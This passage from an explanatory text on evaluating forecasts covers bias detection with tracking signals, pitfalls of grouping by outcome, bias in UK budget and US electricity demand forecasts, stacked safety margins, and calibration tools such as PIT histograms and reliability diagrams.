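With forecaster B, the signal rises by about half a point a week and reaches 4 after eight weeks on average. But the rule also often flags forecaster A, who has no bias. A's random errors make the sum wander further from zero over time, and the chance that the signal is outside the limits is about 31% after ten weeks and 53% after 26. If the planner never resets the sum, the rule will eventually flag every forecaster as biased.

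The limits make more sense for methods that adjust to their own errors, such as exponential smoothing, because the adjustment keeps pulling the sum back. Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, simulated 1,000 series with such forecasts and raised the level of demand at a known date. Holding false alarms to one every 100 periods required a limit between 4.0 and 6.3, depending on how fast the forecasts and the signal adapted. A rise of half a standard deviation then took 18 to 24 periods on average to trigger an alarm. Another version of the signal, which replaces the running sum with a weighted average that gives recent errors more weight, took 39 to 79 periods because old errors faded before enough new ones had accumulated. For a rise of three standard deviations, both versions gave an alarm within two to four periods.

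Gardner therefore recommended the running sum for expensive or fast-moving stock and the smoothed version for items where small changes aren't worth anyone's time. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) used different performance criteria and reached the opposite conclusion about which version is better. It also warned that published limits can produce false-alarm rates far from the stated rates. An organisation would do best to test its limits on its own past errors before relying on either version.

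Alarms are useful only if someone can do something worthwhile in response. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, ran tracking signals on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and chose a new exponential smoothing model whenever the signal crossed its limit. At a horizon of three months, using the smoothed signal this way gave forecasts as accurate as choosing a new model every month. A fixed schedule with the same number of model searches did just as well, so the timing of the alarms added nothing. There was little accuracy to gain, since never changing the model raised the error by only 0.87%. The result gives reason to expect little from alarms that trigger a new choice among similar models, but it does not bear on alarms that lead a planner to correct a bias or question whoever supplied the forecast.

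For a single test at the end of a record, a standard formula gives the number of weeks required. To have an 80% chance of detecting B's bias with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the district needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 18}{8}\right)^2 \approx 40 \text{ weeks}$$

By then B's forecasts have, on average, fallen short by a total of 320 bed-weeks. A bias of 4 would take four times as long to detect, about three years. With monthly forecasts, even the bias of 8 would take more than three years to detect, and with yearly forecasts the test is close to useless. These estimates again assume independent errors. If a flu wave pushes need above forecast for a month, those four weeks are weaker evidence of bias than four unconnected weeks would be. Anyone testing 200 unbiased sites at the 5% level should also expect about ten to fail by chance.

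The district doesn't have to wait 40 weeks before acting. It can add the mean of B's past errors to each new forecast. This correction is noisy at first, but it reduces B's expected squared error once it is based on at least six weeks of errors. Correcting a forecaster that has no bias makes its forecasts less accurate. For A, which has none, the same correction after six weeks would raise the mean squared error from 400 to 467. When there is little evidence, applying part of the correction is a sensible compromise, especially if the planner already has some reason to suspect a bias.

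### Why not to group by outcome

Even the best possible forecasts will look biased if they are compared with what happened only in the weeks when demand was high. This comparison is a natural way to check whether forecasts fail when demand is high.

Suppose the predictable part of a district's bed need varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and unpredictable events add or subtract an amount with the same standard deviation. A forecaster who knows the predictable part exactly, and reports it, does as well as anyone can. In weeks when need turns out to be 150, this forecaster's predictions average 125, because such weeks usually combine a high predictable need with unpredictable events that raise it further. In weeks when need is 50, the predictions average 75. An evaluator who groups weeks by outcome would conclude that the forecaster underestimates peaks and overestimates quiet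 weeks.

Grouping by forecast avoids the mistake. In weeks when the same forecaster predicts 125, need averages 125. Tichy recommends this comparison, with the forecasts sorted into ranges wide enough to contain a useful number of cases. The problem with grouping by outcome is clearest when sales are zero. A sensible forecast of average sales is above zero for any item that might sell, so every item that sold nothing was over-forecast. Whether an outcome counts as high also depends on the setting. In Tichy's example, ten luxury cars are probably a small dealer's best day in a decade, while ten bottles of orange juice are a poor day for a supermarket.

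Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, measured how much the choice of cases can distort a comparison of forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, where a third of the variance was predictable. One forecaster reported the predictable part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. The extremist's mean absolute error was about four times as large over all cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller over the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). An organisation that reviews its forecasts only after a crisis makes the second kind of comparison, which gives forecasters a reason to predict crises all the time.

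The direction of the regression matters for the same reason. Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed outcomes on forecasts, because forecasts are available first. Regressing forecasts on outcomes instead gives a slope of one third for the perfect forecaster in Lerch and colleagues' simulation, which an evaluator may mistake for excessive caution. An evaluator can safely group forecasts by anything known when the forecast was made, such as season or district.

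### Bias in warehouses and stockrooms

In *Quantifying costs of forecast errors* (2009), Sanders and Graman simulated a labour-intensive warehouse using cost data from a real one, and varied the bias and the spread of its forecasts separately. Bias affected costs considerably more than spread did, and high bias combined with high spread was especially damaging. Bias in the cheaper direction saved money up to a point, after which costs rose quickly. Exceeding the best amount of bias appeared to be worse than having none. In *Improving warehouse labour efficiency by intentional forecast bias* (2018), Kim, Dekker and Heij found a case for deliberate over-forecasting, but only for some stages of the work.

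Sanders and Graman (2016) extended the simulation to a retailer and its supplier in *Impact of Bias Magnification on Supply Chain Costs*, and bias again raised costs more than spread did. Sharing forecasts between the two companies reduced the damage from a wide spread but was much less effective against a high bias. This is plausible, since sharing a biased forecast doesn't remove its bias.

Bias does not always matter more than spread. In the bed example, 10 extra units of spread add 14 to the weekly cost, while a bias of 10 adds at most 4. A downward bias adds more than the same increase in spread only when it exceeds about 30 beds, and an upward bias never adds more. Each week is separate in this example, and the district adjusts its margin to the spread. Bias should matter more where unmet work carries over from week to week, because a persistent shortfall then builds up while random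 errors partly cancel.

The direction of a bias may decide whether a planner should use the forecast. In *Simulating the Impact of Forecast Related Overbooking and Underbooking Behavior* (2023), Seiringer, Felberbauer and Altendorfer simulated a factory whose customers revise their expected orders every day for ten days before delivery. They compared a planning method that relies on those forecasts with one that ignores them and starts production when stock falls below a set level. When customers' early figures were too low and uncertainty was small, ignoring the forecasts was cheaper. When the early figures were too high, the method that used them reduced costs by 8% to 30%. The researchers tuned each method's settings, such as safety stock, to each scenario, so a factory that had not noticed its customers' bias would probably have benefited less from the forecasts.

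Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, tested whether it is worth giving up accuracy for less bias. They used 173 weeks of sales for 229 products from a British maker of cleaning and hygiene goods, and kept the last 52 weeks for testing. All the forecasts used exponential smoothing, which requires choosing how much weight to give recent sales. Forecasters usually choose the weight that minimises squared error on past data. Kourentzes and colleagues instead simulated the company's stock and chose the weight that brought service, measured as how often stock lasted until the next delivery, closest to its target. The table shows the results relative to the usual method.

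| Lead time | Service target | Weekly squared-error measure | Error on lead-time total | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 90% | +3.3% | +8.6% | −32.2% |
| 3 weeks | 95% | +3.3% | +8.6% | −47.6% |
| 3 weeks | 99% | +6.2% | +15.7% | −62.4% |
| 5 weeks | 90% | +0.9% | +2.8% | −25.5% |
| 5 weeks | 95% | +0.8% | +3.1% | −36.8% |
| 5 weeks | 99% | +2.3% | +8.9% | −52.7% |

Kourentzes and colleagues summarise the loss of accuracy as at most 9%, but in their detailed results the biggest cut in bias, 62%, came with an increase of nearly 16% in the error on total demand over the lead time, the quantity that matters most for ordering. Even so, the less accurate forecasts brought service closer to its targets, and the company would have had fewer unmet orders for a given amount of stock.

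They attribute the improvement to the lower bias. The experiment can't quite establish that, because the new method was also the only one tuned for service, and service was part of the test. For one product they show the weights that the two approaches chose. Minimising squared error gave recent sales a weight of 0.03, and the stock simulation gave them 0.36. The higher weight by itself tends to reduce bias. Exponential smoothing moves the forecast by the weight $\alpha$ times the latest error, so over $n$ periods with a fixed weight

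$$\bar{e} = \frac{\text{last forecast} - \text{first forecast}}{\alpha\, n}$$

For the same net movement in the forecast, a weight of 0.36 gives a mean error about a twelfth as large as a weight of 0.03. But the higher weight also makes the forecast react more to random ups and downs. The naive method uses the maximum weight, 1, which explains its low bias and poor inventory score in the comparison by Petropoulos and colleagues. A planner who judged methods only by how low their bias was would choose the naive method.

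## Why planning forecasts lean, and whether they ever should

Forecasts for public budgets and electricity demand have erred in one direction for years at a time. Subtracting the average past error corrects this lean only while its cause persists. A forecaster who is slow to accept a change in trend may stop leaning once the evidence is overwhelming, and one who inflates the figures on purpose may inflate them further after learning that the planner trims them.

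### Growth and borrowing in Britain

The Treasury made the UK government's official economic and budget forecasts until 2010, when the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) took over. According to *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), observers thought the Treasury started from the borrowing and spending it wanted and changed its forecasts to fit. The temptation was strong because the government's borrowing rules apply several years ahead, so a minister who could raise the growth forecast could spend more without appearing to break them.

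Moving the forecasts out of the Treasury did not end the optimism about growth. According to the OBR's July 2025 evaluation, as quoted by the financial news service MNI, its forecasts of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) since 2010 were on average 0.4 percentage points too low one year ahead, 0.3 points too high two years ahead and 0.7 points too high five years ahead. Other forecasters of the UK economy made almost the same average errors, 0.5 points too low one year ahead and 0.6 points too high five years ahead.

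The 0.7-point error is in annual growth at the five-year horizon, and errors in earlier years add to it or offset it. If the errors for the third and fourth years are evenly spaced between those for the second and fifth, GDP after five years is about 1.6% smaller than forecast. UK GDP was about £2.9 trillion in 2024–25 and government receipts were 38.8% of it, so revenue would be about £18 billion a year below forecast, provided prices rose as forecast. Schomberg reported for Reuters that in March 2025 the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, had a margin of just under £10 billion for meeting the borrowing rules.

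Inflation often differs from forecast, and the difference can outweigh the effect of an overoptimistic growth forecast on revenue. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) examines the forecasts for 2024–25, when the economy grew by 1.5%. The OBR had forecast 1.2% growth one year ahead and 2.1% two years ahead, following the usual pattern of greater optimism at longer horizons. But the two-year forecast also badly underestimated inflation, which raised wages and spending in cash terms, and receipts were £35 billion higher than forecast.

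Borrowing that year was £152 billion. The OBR had forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024, so both forecasts were more than 40% too low. The March 2024 forecast of receipts was almost exactly right, and nearly all the error came from spending, which was £64 billion higher than forecast. Of this, about £26 billion came from policy decisions that ministers took after the forecast, £18 billion from inflation and interest rates, and £19 billion from the way the OBR forecast particular kinds of spending.

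It is hard to blame the OBR for the £26 billion, because it has to assume that the government will do what it has announced, although it notes that later policy changes are "the rule rather than the exception". If ministers announce tight spending plans and then loosen them, the forecasts will be too low year after year. Fuel duty shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Governments have repeatedly frozen it after the OBR had assumed higher rates, and the freeze announced in spring 2024 alone cost an estimated £3.1 billion in 2024–25. The official forecast shows what borrowing would be under announced policy, so a planner who wants to know what borrowing will be needs a different forecast.

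In November 2025 the OBR lowered its forecast of average growth by 0.3 points a year because it expected lower productivity growth. Allan Monks, a JP Morgan economist quoted by Schomberg, had estimated that a cut of 0.1 to 0.2 points would cost the public finances £9 billion to £18 billion a year, which implies £27 billion for 0.3 points. But in the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), forecast borrowing for 2029–30 rose by only £6 billion before new policies. Higher forecasts of wages and inflation helped to raise expected receipts by £16 billion, while expected spending rose by £22 billion. A lean in the growth forecast can therefore threaten a budget even when other forecast changes offset part of its effect on borrowing.

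### Power stations and the end of a trend

American electricity consumption grew by about 7% a year for decades before the 1973 oil crisis. At that rate demand doubles in ten years, about the time it took to plan and build a large power station. After 1973 growth fell to 2% to 3% a year. At 2.5%, demand rises by only 28% in ten years.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities in Washington State, set out to build five nuclear plants because it expected electricity demand to grow fast. In 1976 the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that supplied much of the region's electricity, added to the pressure by warning utilities that it could not guarantee to meet their growing needs after 1983. The estimated cost of the five plants rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion, and higher electricity prices reduced demand further. The consortium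 finished one plant. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others, then the largest municipal default in American history. Seattle had declined to join those two projects in 1976, after a study for its city utility favoured conservation.

Forecasters in the rest of the country were also slow to adjust. Nelson and Peck (1985), in *The NERC Fan*, reviewed the ten-year forecasts that the industry's reliability council published each year since 1974. Each forecast was lower than the one before but still rose faster than demand, so on a chart the forecasts fanned out above the actual figures.

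Utilities were still too optimistic a generation later. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, compared the plans that twelve western US utilities made in the mid-2000s with later demand, and found that most had overestimated growth in both total consumption and peak demand. A severe recession hit in the middle of that period, so part of the error was bad luck.

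### The dispute over data centres

By 2025 American utilities were forecasting rapid growth again. The consultancy Grid Strategies added up their forecasts in its 2025 report on load growth and found that utilities expected peak demand to rise by 166 GW by 2030, more than a fifth of the existing national peak. Three years earlier, the equivalent five-year forecast had been 24 GW. Data centres accounted for about 90 GW of the 166 GW.

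Several pieces of evidence suggest that 166 GW is too high. Grid Strategies itself put the overstatement at about 25 GW, because market analysts expected data centres to add no more than about 65 GW. Another consultancy, London Economics, calculated in 2025 that forecasts of this kind would require American data centres to take about 90% of the world's supply of the relevant chips. The most direct evidence comes from Ohio, where data centres had asked the utility AEP Ohio for about 30 GW. In 2025 the state approved a rule that made large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they asked for, whether or not they used it. Requests then fell to about 13 GW. Some of the lost projects may have moved to other states, but many were probably speculative.

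The case that forecasts have been too low rests on how quickly demand has grown. Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, with hardly any growth, and 176 TWh in 2023. A utility that had extrapolated from the flat years would have missed almost two-thirds of the 2023 demand. Even without the full 25 GW, the utilities' forecast would be 141 GW, nearly six times what they expected three years earlier.

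Most parties to the dispute have something to gain from the answer. Private utilities in the US usually earn a regulated return on what they invest, so a high forecast supports a larger and more profitable building programme. Developers want to secure a grid connection before their rivals do. Grid Strategies called the forecasts too high even though it favours building more transmission lines, which growing demand makes easier to justify. London Economics worked for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes new gas plants. The Ohio figures are more persuasive than any of the forecasts because they show what developers did when a request began to cost money.

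### How a lean gets into a forecast

People who bid for money or capacity have a reason to forecast high, and fear of blame can have the same effect even when no one stands to profit. The Washington consortium had no shareholders, but a utility manager who runs out of electricity faces a public inquiry, while the cost of an unneeded plant is spread over many customers' bills for decades. Governments are tempted to forecast high growth. Torsten Bell told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the OBR's central task is to remove the risk of optimism from budget forecasts.

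Comparing forecasters with different incentives can show how much the incentives matter. The OBR's growth forecasts had nearly the same average error as those of outside forecasters, who had no budget to protect. Political pressure therefore probably doesn't explain most of the OBR's error five years ahead. The comparison is imperfect because forecasters read one another's work and may make the same mistakes.

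Double counting can also make forecasts too high. A developer who wants one data centre may ask three utilities for a connection, and each utility may add the full load to its forecast. The national total then includes two data centres that nobody intends to build, even if each utility's forecast looks reasonable on its own.

Something similar may have happened in the OBR's forecast for 2025, which put growth at 2% when it turned out to be 1.4%. The OBR first makes a forecast without new policies and then adds their effects. Much of the extra spending in the October 2024 budget had already begun by then, so it was probably already affecting the data behind the first forecast, and adding its effects again would have counted them twice. The OBR lists this double counting as one possible explanation, along with American trade policy and a weaker economy than it had assumed, but one year's error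 isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

Forecasters' slowness to adjust when a trend changes probably explains more of the OBR's record. *The Missing Link*, published by NIESR, a research institute that also publishes economic forecasts, attributes the persistent overestimates of productivity largely to an assumption that growth would return to its average rate. It adds that these errors contributed to missed debt targets and led successive finance ministers to try to tighten their budgets.

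Suppose productivity has grown by 2% a year for 30 years and then slows permanently to 0.5%. A forecaster who averages the whole record will forecast 1.6% ten years after the break and 1.5% after fifteen. Averaging only the last five years removes the upward lean within five years, but a single recession will pull the forecast down sharply. Forecasters learn even more slowly at long horizons, because nobody can check a five-year forecast made in 2010 until 2015.

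The OBR also had reasons to be cautious about changing its view. The Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters* (2025) shows that, outside the pandemic, the OBR made no big change to its medium-term view of productivity between 2017 and the downgrade of November 2025. Before that downgrade, IPPR, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *Navigating in the fog* that a cut would be premature. It accepted that the forecast had often been too optimistic, but pointed out that the latest data agreed with the forecast and that some of the past weakness came from austerity and the pandemic.

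Events since then have partly supported each side. In its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR reported that recent growth had been stronger than it expected and that it regarded the improvement as lasting. It raised its estimate of the economy's current capacity but not its medium-term forecast for the main component of productivity growth. An organisation that corrects a lean after fifteen years may do so just as the trend changes again. *Improving forecasting accuracy at the OBR* (2026), by three Oxford economists, proposes a method for adjusting forecasts soon after an unexpected shift and reports that the method forecasts UK productivity better than the OBR did.

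People can bias statistical forecasts by adjusting them. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff often changed their software's figures. Downward adjustments usually improved accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less successful, because staff tended to make them too large or when demand was about to fall. Small adjustments in either direction often reduced accuracy.

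Some of the OBR's forecasts for individual items have leaned this way. The OBR assumes that government departments will spend less than their full capital budgets, and in two successive years it assumed too much underspending, which made its borrowing forecast too low. It has also consistently underestimated receipts from the tax on insurance premiums, which makes the borrowing forecast too high and partly offsets the first error.

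### Can a lean be rational?

A forecaster may have a good reason to lean high when shortages are worse than surpluses. In the bed example, a district that simply opens as many beds as its forecaster reports is best off with a report of 117, although the expected need is 100. The forecasts will then be 17 beds too high on average and will exceed the actual need in 80% of weeks, so the forecaster would fail a standard test for bias.

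Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*, turned the problem round. Usually an evaluator assumes that errors in both directions are equally costly and asks whether the forecasts are rational. They assumed instead that the forecaster is rational and asked what costs would explain the forecasts. When costs are proportional to the size of the error, the simplest version needs only a count. If $p$ is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast, the implied costs are

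$$\frac{c_{\text{short}}}{c_{\text{surplus}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the district, $p$ is 0.8 and the implied ratio is 4, which matches the true ratio. IFS's *Chancellors' responses to economic news* reports that British borrowing has exceeded the median forecast on three-quarters of occasions since 1982–83, so $p$ is about a quarter and the implied ratio is one third. A forecaster who produced this record on purpose would have to think that overestimating borrowing is three times as bad as underestimating it. That view might suit a minister who wants to spend more now, but it is hard to see why an independent forecaster would hold it.

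The count alone can never prove that a forecaster is irrational, since some ratio of costs will fit any value of $p$ between 0 and 1. Elliott and colleagues therefore added a test. If the costs stay the same, the share of outcomes at or below the forecast should also stay the same under any conditions the forecaster knew in advance. A district forecaster who aims at the 0.8 quantile should be too high in 80% of winter weeks and 80% of summer weeks. One who is too high in 65% of winter weeks and 95% of summer weeks has the right average but has not adjusted properly for the season, and no fixed ratio of costs can explain the difference. When Elliott and colleagues applied their method to budget deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, allowing for unequal costs could change whether the forecasts were judged rational.

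The OBR's growth forecasts fit this explanation badly. They are too low one year ahead and too high two and five years ahead. Deliberate caution could explain the low forecasts and deliberate optimism the high ones, but overestimating growth would then have to be the worse error for the forecaster at one year, and underestimating it the worse error at two and five. An assumption that growth soon returns to its old average is a simpler explanation for the optimism at longer horizons, but it doesn't explain the pessimism at one year.

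Gilliland, who writes about business forecasting, holds that a forecast should not lean deliberately but remain the best estimate of what will happen, with any margin added in the plan. There are strong practical reasons for this. Someone who receives the figure 117 cannot tell whether it already includes a margin. If it does, a neighbouring district with different costs cannot use it, and an evaluator cannot tell whether errors come from poor forecasting or from the margin. The forecaster may also have the costs wrong, or may be using their own. For example, a regulated utility that earns a return on every plant it builds loses little from a surplus, but its customers pay for it.

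British budgeting already separates the two roles. The OBR publishes a central forecast, and the finance minister decides how much margin to leave. In November 2025 the margin against the main borrowing rule was £22 billion, compared with an average of £29 billion under previous ministers. The OBR's forecast for the relevant year typically moves by £21 billion between one budget event and the next, before counting new policies. If these changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, there is about a 20% chance that the next one will use up the whole margin. If the forecast instead worsens by £10 billion on average each time, the chance is nearly a third. By October 2026 the margin was £15 billion, and productivity growth half a percentage point lower than forecast could add £40 billion to borrowing.

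A forecaster can report a number other than the mean and still keep the forecast separate from the margin. If the forecaster gives the district 117 and labels it as the 0.8 quantile, the planner knows not to add a second margin. A deliberate lean is defensible when everyone who uses the number knows what it is and when the planner, not the forecaster, has supplied the costs of providing too much and too little. If either condition fails, the best estimate is safer.

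### Margins on top of margins

Unlabelled margins do the most damage in large organisations, where several people may adjust the same forecast. If three people each add 10% to be safe, the final figure is 33% above the original. American electricity planners commonly keep a reserve of about 15% above forecast peak demand, so a forecast that is already 10% too high leads to capacity about 27% above the expected peak.

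Adding up sites makes the problem worse. Suppose a region contains 16 districts like the one in the bed example. Their needs vary independently, and the region can move patients and staff between them. The standard deviation for the whole region is then 80 beds, only four times that of one district, and a single regional margin of 67 is enough. With the same costs as before, each added layer has this effect:

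| How the region sets its total | Beds opened | Expected weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected need, no margin | 1,600 | 160 |
| One margin for the whole region | 1,667 | 112 |
| Each district adds its own margin | 1,869 | 269 |
| The region then adds its margin to the districts' total | 1,937 | 337 |
| The health ministry adds another 5% | 2,034 | 434 |

Everyone in this chain has acted prudently, but the result costs almost four times as much as a single margin and far more than no margin at all, even though missing beds are the more expensive mistake. If the districts could not share beds, their own margins would be right and 1,869 would be the correct total, but the two later additions would still be waste.

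A region that notices the surplus may start trimming the districts' figures. Cutting each figure by 15% turns 117 back into about 100, and the region can then add its own margin. But if the region adds no margin, a district that honestly reported 100 gets 85 beds. Its expected cost rises to about 73 a week, compared with 28 for the best plan, so it has a good reason to report 117 next year.

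## Calibration: whether stated uncertainty can be trusted

If a forecaster's 0.8 quantile for the number of beds needed is 117, a district can open 117 beds and expect to run short in one week out of five. But if need exceeds the forecaster's 0.8 quantile in one week out of three, the forecaster is poorly calibrated, and the district will run short more often than it intended.

### Events, quantiles and whole distributions

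For yes-or-no events, a forecaster is calibrated if the events they rate at 30% happen on 30% of occasions, and likewise for every other probability they use. If $Y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, and $p$ is the forecast probability, then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

For quantiles, evaluators check coverage, the share of outcomes at or below the quantile. Let $\hat{q}_t(\tau)$ be the forecast quantile at level $\tau$ for period $t$, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Over many forecasts,

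$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{y_t \le \hat{q}_t(\tau)\} \approx \tau$$

An 80% interval should likewise contain about 80% of outcomes.

To check a whole distribution, evaluators use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecast is a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and actual need is 110, the PIT is 0.69. A calibrated forecaster's PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, because a tenth of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile, another tenth between the 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles, and so on.

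Calibration is distinct from bias and accuracy. A forecaster with no bias can still understate the spread of possible outcomes, and one who makes large errors is calibrated if the stated spread is equally large. Sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast distribution, depends only on the forecast, so unlike calibration it can be measured before the outcome is known, usually as the average width of the intervals.

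### Calibrated and nearly useless

If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecasts to decide which day to hold a picnic.

The same can happen with bed forecasts. Suppose expected need varies from week to week with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and actual need varies around each week's expected need, also with a standard deviation of 20. Over the long run, need has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 28. A forecaster who reports this long-run distribution every week is calibrated. The district would open 124 beds every week and run short in 20% of weeks, as planned. But its expected cost would be 39.6 a week, compared with 28.0 using a forecaster who knew each week's expected need. In weeks when expected need was 120, the district would run short 42% of the time.

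In 2007 Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery described the goal of forecasting as "maximising the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", a principle that Kocsis and Baran (2026) quote and follow in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. Under this principle, a planner choosing between calibrated forecasters should prefer the one with the narrowest distributions. Calibration has to come first because any forecaster can produce narrow distributions by ignoring uncertainty. The principle doesn't specify how much miscalibration a planner should accept in exchange for better information, which is one reason forecasters also use scores that combine calibration and sharpness.

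### Reading the diagrams

A reliability diagram shows calibration for yes-or-no events. The evaluator groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. The stated probabilities are too high if all the points lie below the diagonal and too low if they all lie above it. Overconfidence makes the line through the points flatter than the diagonal. For example, events rated at 90% might happen 70% of the time and events rated at 10% might happen 30%. Underconfidence makes the line steeper than the diagonal. A forecaster who always reports the long-run average has a single point, which lies on the diagonal.

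In a small group of forecasts, the share of events that happen can differ widely from the stated probability by chance. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 events a 30% chance, anywhere from 2 to 10 of them could easily happen, so an evaluator should show the size of each group.

Weather services usually express uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions. To draw a rank histogram, the evaluator sorts the members of each ensemble and records where the outcome falls among them. Nine members leave ten possible positions, and each should be equally common. A histogram of PITs in ten bars works the same way for a full distribution. These are the bars for four forecasters of the district's need, whose true spread is 20:

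| Forecaster | Lowest tenth | Middle eight tenths | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 80% | 10% | Flat |
| States a spread of 15 | 17% | 66% | 17% | U |
| States a spread of 25 | 5% | 89% | 5% | Hump |
| Mean 8 beds too low | 5% | 76% | 19% | Slope |

These shapes can mislead. A forecaster who states the right spread but is 10 beds too low all winter and 10 too high all summer also produces a U, with 13% in each outer bar. Widening the distribution would flatten the histogram, but correcting each season's bias would be far more useful. Ties can also distort the histogram. *RainAtlas* (2026), a rainfall dataset, warns that dry days often tie with several ensemble members, and that counting all these days in the lowest position makes the forecasts look too wet. Spare parts with many weeks of zero demand would wrongly make demand forecasts look too high in the same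 way. Kocsis and Baran avoid this problem by breaking ties at random.

### What calibration is worth to the district

Suppose a forecaster has the right mean for next week's bed need but believes the spread is 15 when it is 20. An empty bed still costs 1. The table compares this forecaster with a calibrated one, first at the usual shortage cost of 4 and then at 19, which makes the 0.95 quantile the best plan.

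| Cost of a missing bed | Stated spread | Beds opened | Weeks short | Cost the district expects | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 117 | 20% | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 4 | 15 | 113 | 26% | 21.0 | 28.7 |
| 19 | 20 | 133 | 5% | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| 19 | 15 | 125 | 11% | 30.9 | 45.6 |

With the lower shortage cost, overconfidence raises the actual cost by only 2%, because cost changes little near the best plan. Overconfidence matters more when shortages are very expensive, because the planner then relies on the tail of the distribution. In both cases the district badly underestimates what its plan will cost. It budgets for 21.0 or 30.9 and pays over a third more in one case and almost half more in the other. When it aims to run short 5% of the time, it runs short more than twice as often.

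Even so, with a shortage cost of 4, the overconfident forecaster is a much better choice than the calibrated one who reports the long-run average, with a weekly cost of 28.7 rather than 39.6. Planners shouldn't reject an informative forecaster for a fault they can correct. If past need stayed at or below this forecaster's stated 0.87 quantile in 80% of weeks, the district can use that quantile whenever it wants the 0.8 quantile, which again gives 117 beds.

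This fault is hard to notice. Counting the weeks in which need exceeds the stated 0.95 quantile would take about two and a half years to reliably distinguish a rate of 11% from the intended 5%, by the standard used earlier for detecting bias. Comparing the size of the errors with the stated spread would take about one year, because every week then provides evidence, but this test relies on the errors following a bell curve.

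Calibration also lets the people a plan serves know how often it will fall short. *CENTILE* (2026), a study of computer networks, uses quantiles as service targets. If engineers give a network link enough capacity for the calibrated 0.95 quantile of traffic, demand will exceed capacity in 5% of intervals.

### Whether to act at all

Some decisions have only two options, such as whether to call in a standby team, close a road or evacuate a building. The usual tool is the cost-loss model. Protection costs $C$ whether or not the event happens. Without protection, the event causes a loss $L$ that protection would have avoided. If the event has probability $p$, going without protection costs $pL$ on average, so the planner should act when

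$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If a standby team costs 10 and a surge in patients without it does 50 worth of avoidable harm, the district should call the team whenever the chance of a surge exceeds 10/50, or 20%. This threshold is the ratio $C/L$, where $C$ is the cost of acting and $L$ is the loss that acting avoids. The newsvendor rule applies the same ratio to one bed at a time, with the surplus cost as $C$ and the sum of the shortage and surplus costs as $L$, which for the district's beds gives 1/5, also 20%. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold, set by the planner's relative tolerance for false alarms and missed events.

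In this model, miscalibration does harm only when it moves a probability across the threshold. If the true chance of a surge is 30% and the forecaster reports 60%, the district still correctly calls the team. If the forecaster reports 15%, the district does nothing and loses 5 on average.

A tiny error near a planner's threshold for acting can therefore matter more than a large one elsewhere. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) illustrates this with a forecaster whose probabilities are within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated forecast of 50%. Suppose this forecaster reports 49.99% before every event and 50.01% before every non-event. A planner who acts only when the forecast exceeds 50% would be wrong every time. The case is contrived, but a measure of miscalibration that ignores the planner's threshold can miss errors that change decisions.

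### Averages that hide failures

Forecasts can have the right coverage on average across a region but still leave some districts short too often. Suppose 16 districts each provide for the 0.95 quantile of forecast demand, so each should run short in 5% of weeks. If twelve of them run short in 3% of weeks and the four poorest run short in 11%, the regional average is exactly 5%. A manager who looks only at the regional average will report that the forecasts are calibrated.

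Good average calibration can also hide errors in high and low forecasts. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested AI models trained on large collections of data from many fields and applied to new series without retraining. Moirai-Small looked well calibrated on hourly air pollution, but when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. Chronos-T5-Small looked well calibrated on traffic speeds, but when it predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 0.9 quantile. Good calibration would have put about 10% of outcomes in each of these ranges. The models exaggerated both high and low values, and the errors cancelled in the average. Grouping cases by outcome can make even good forecasts appear to miss peaks, but the study grouped them by forecast, so that effect does not explain these failures.

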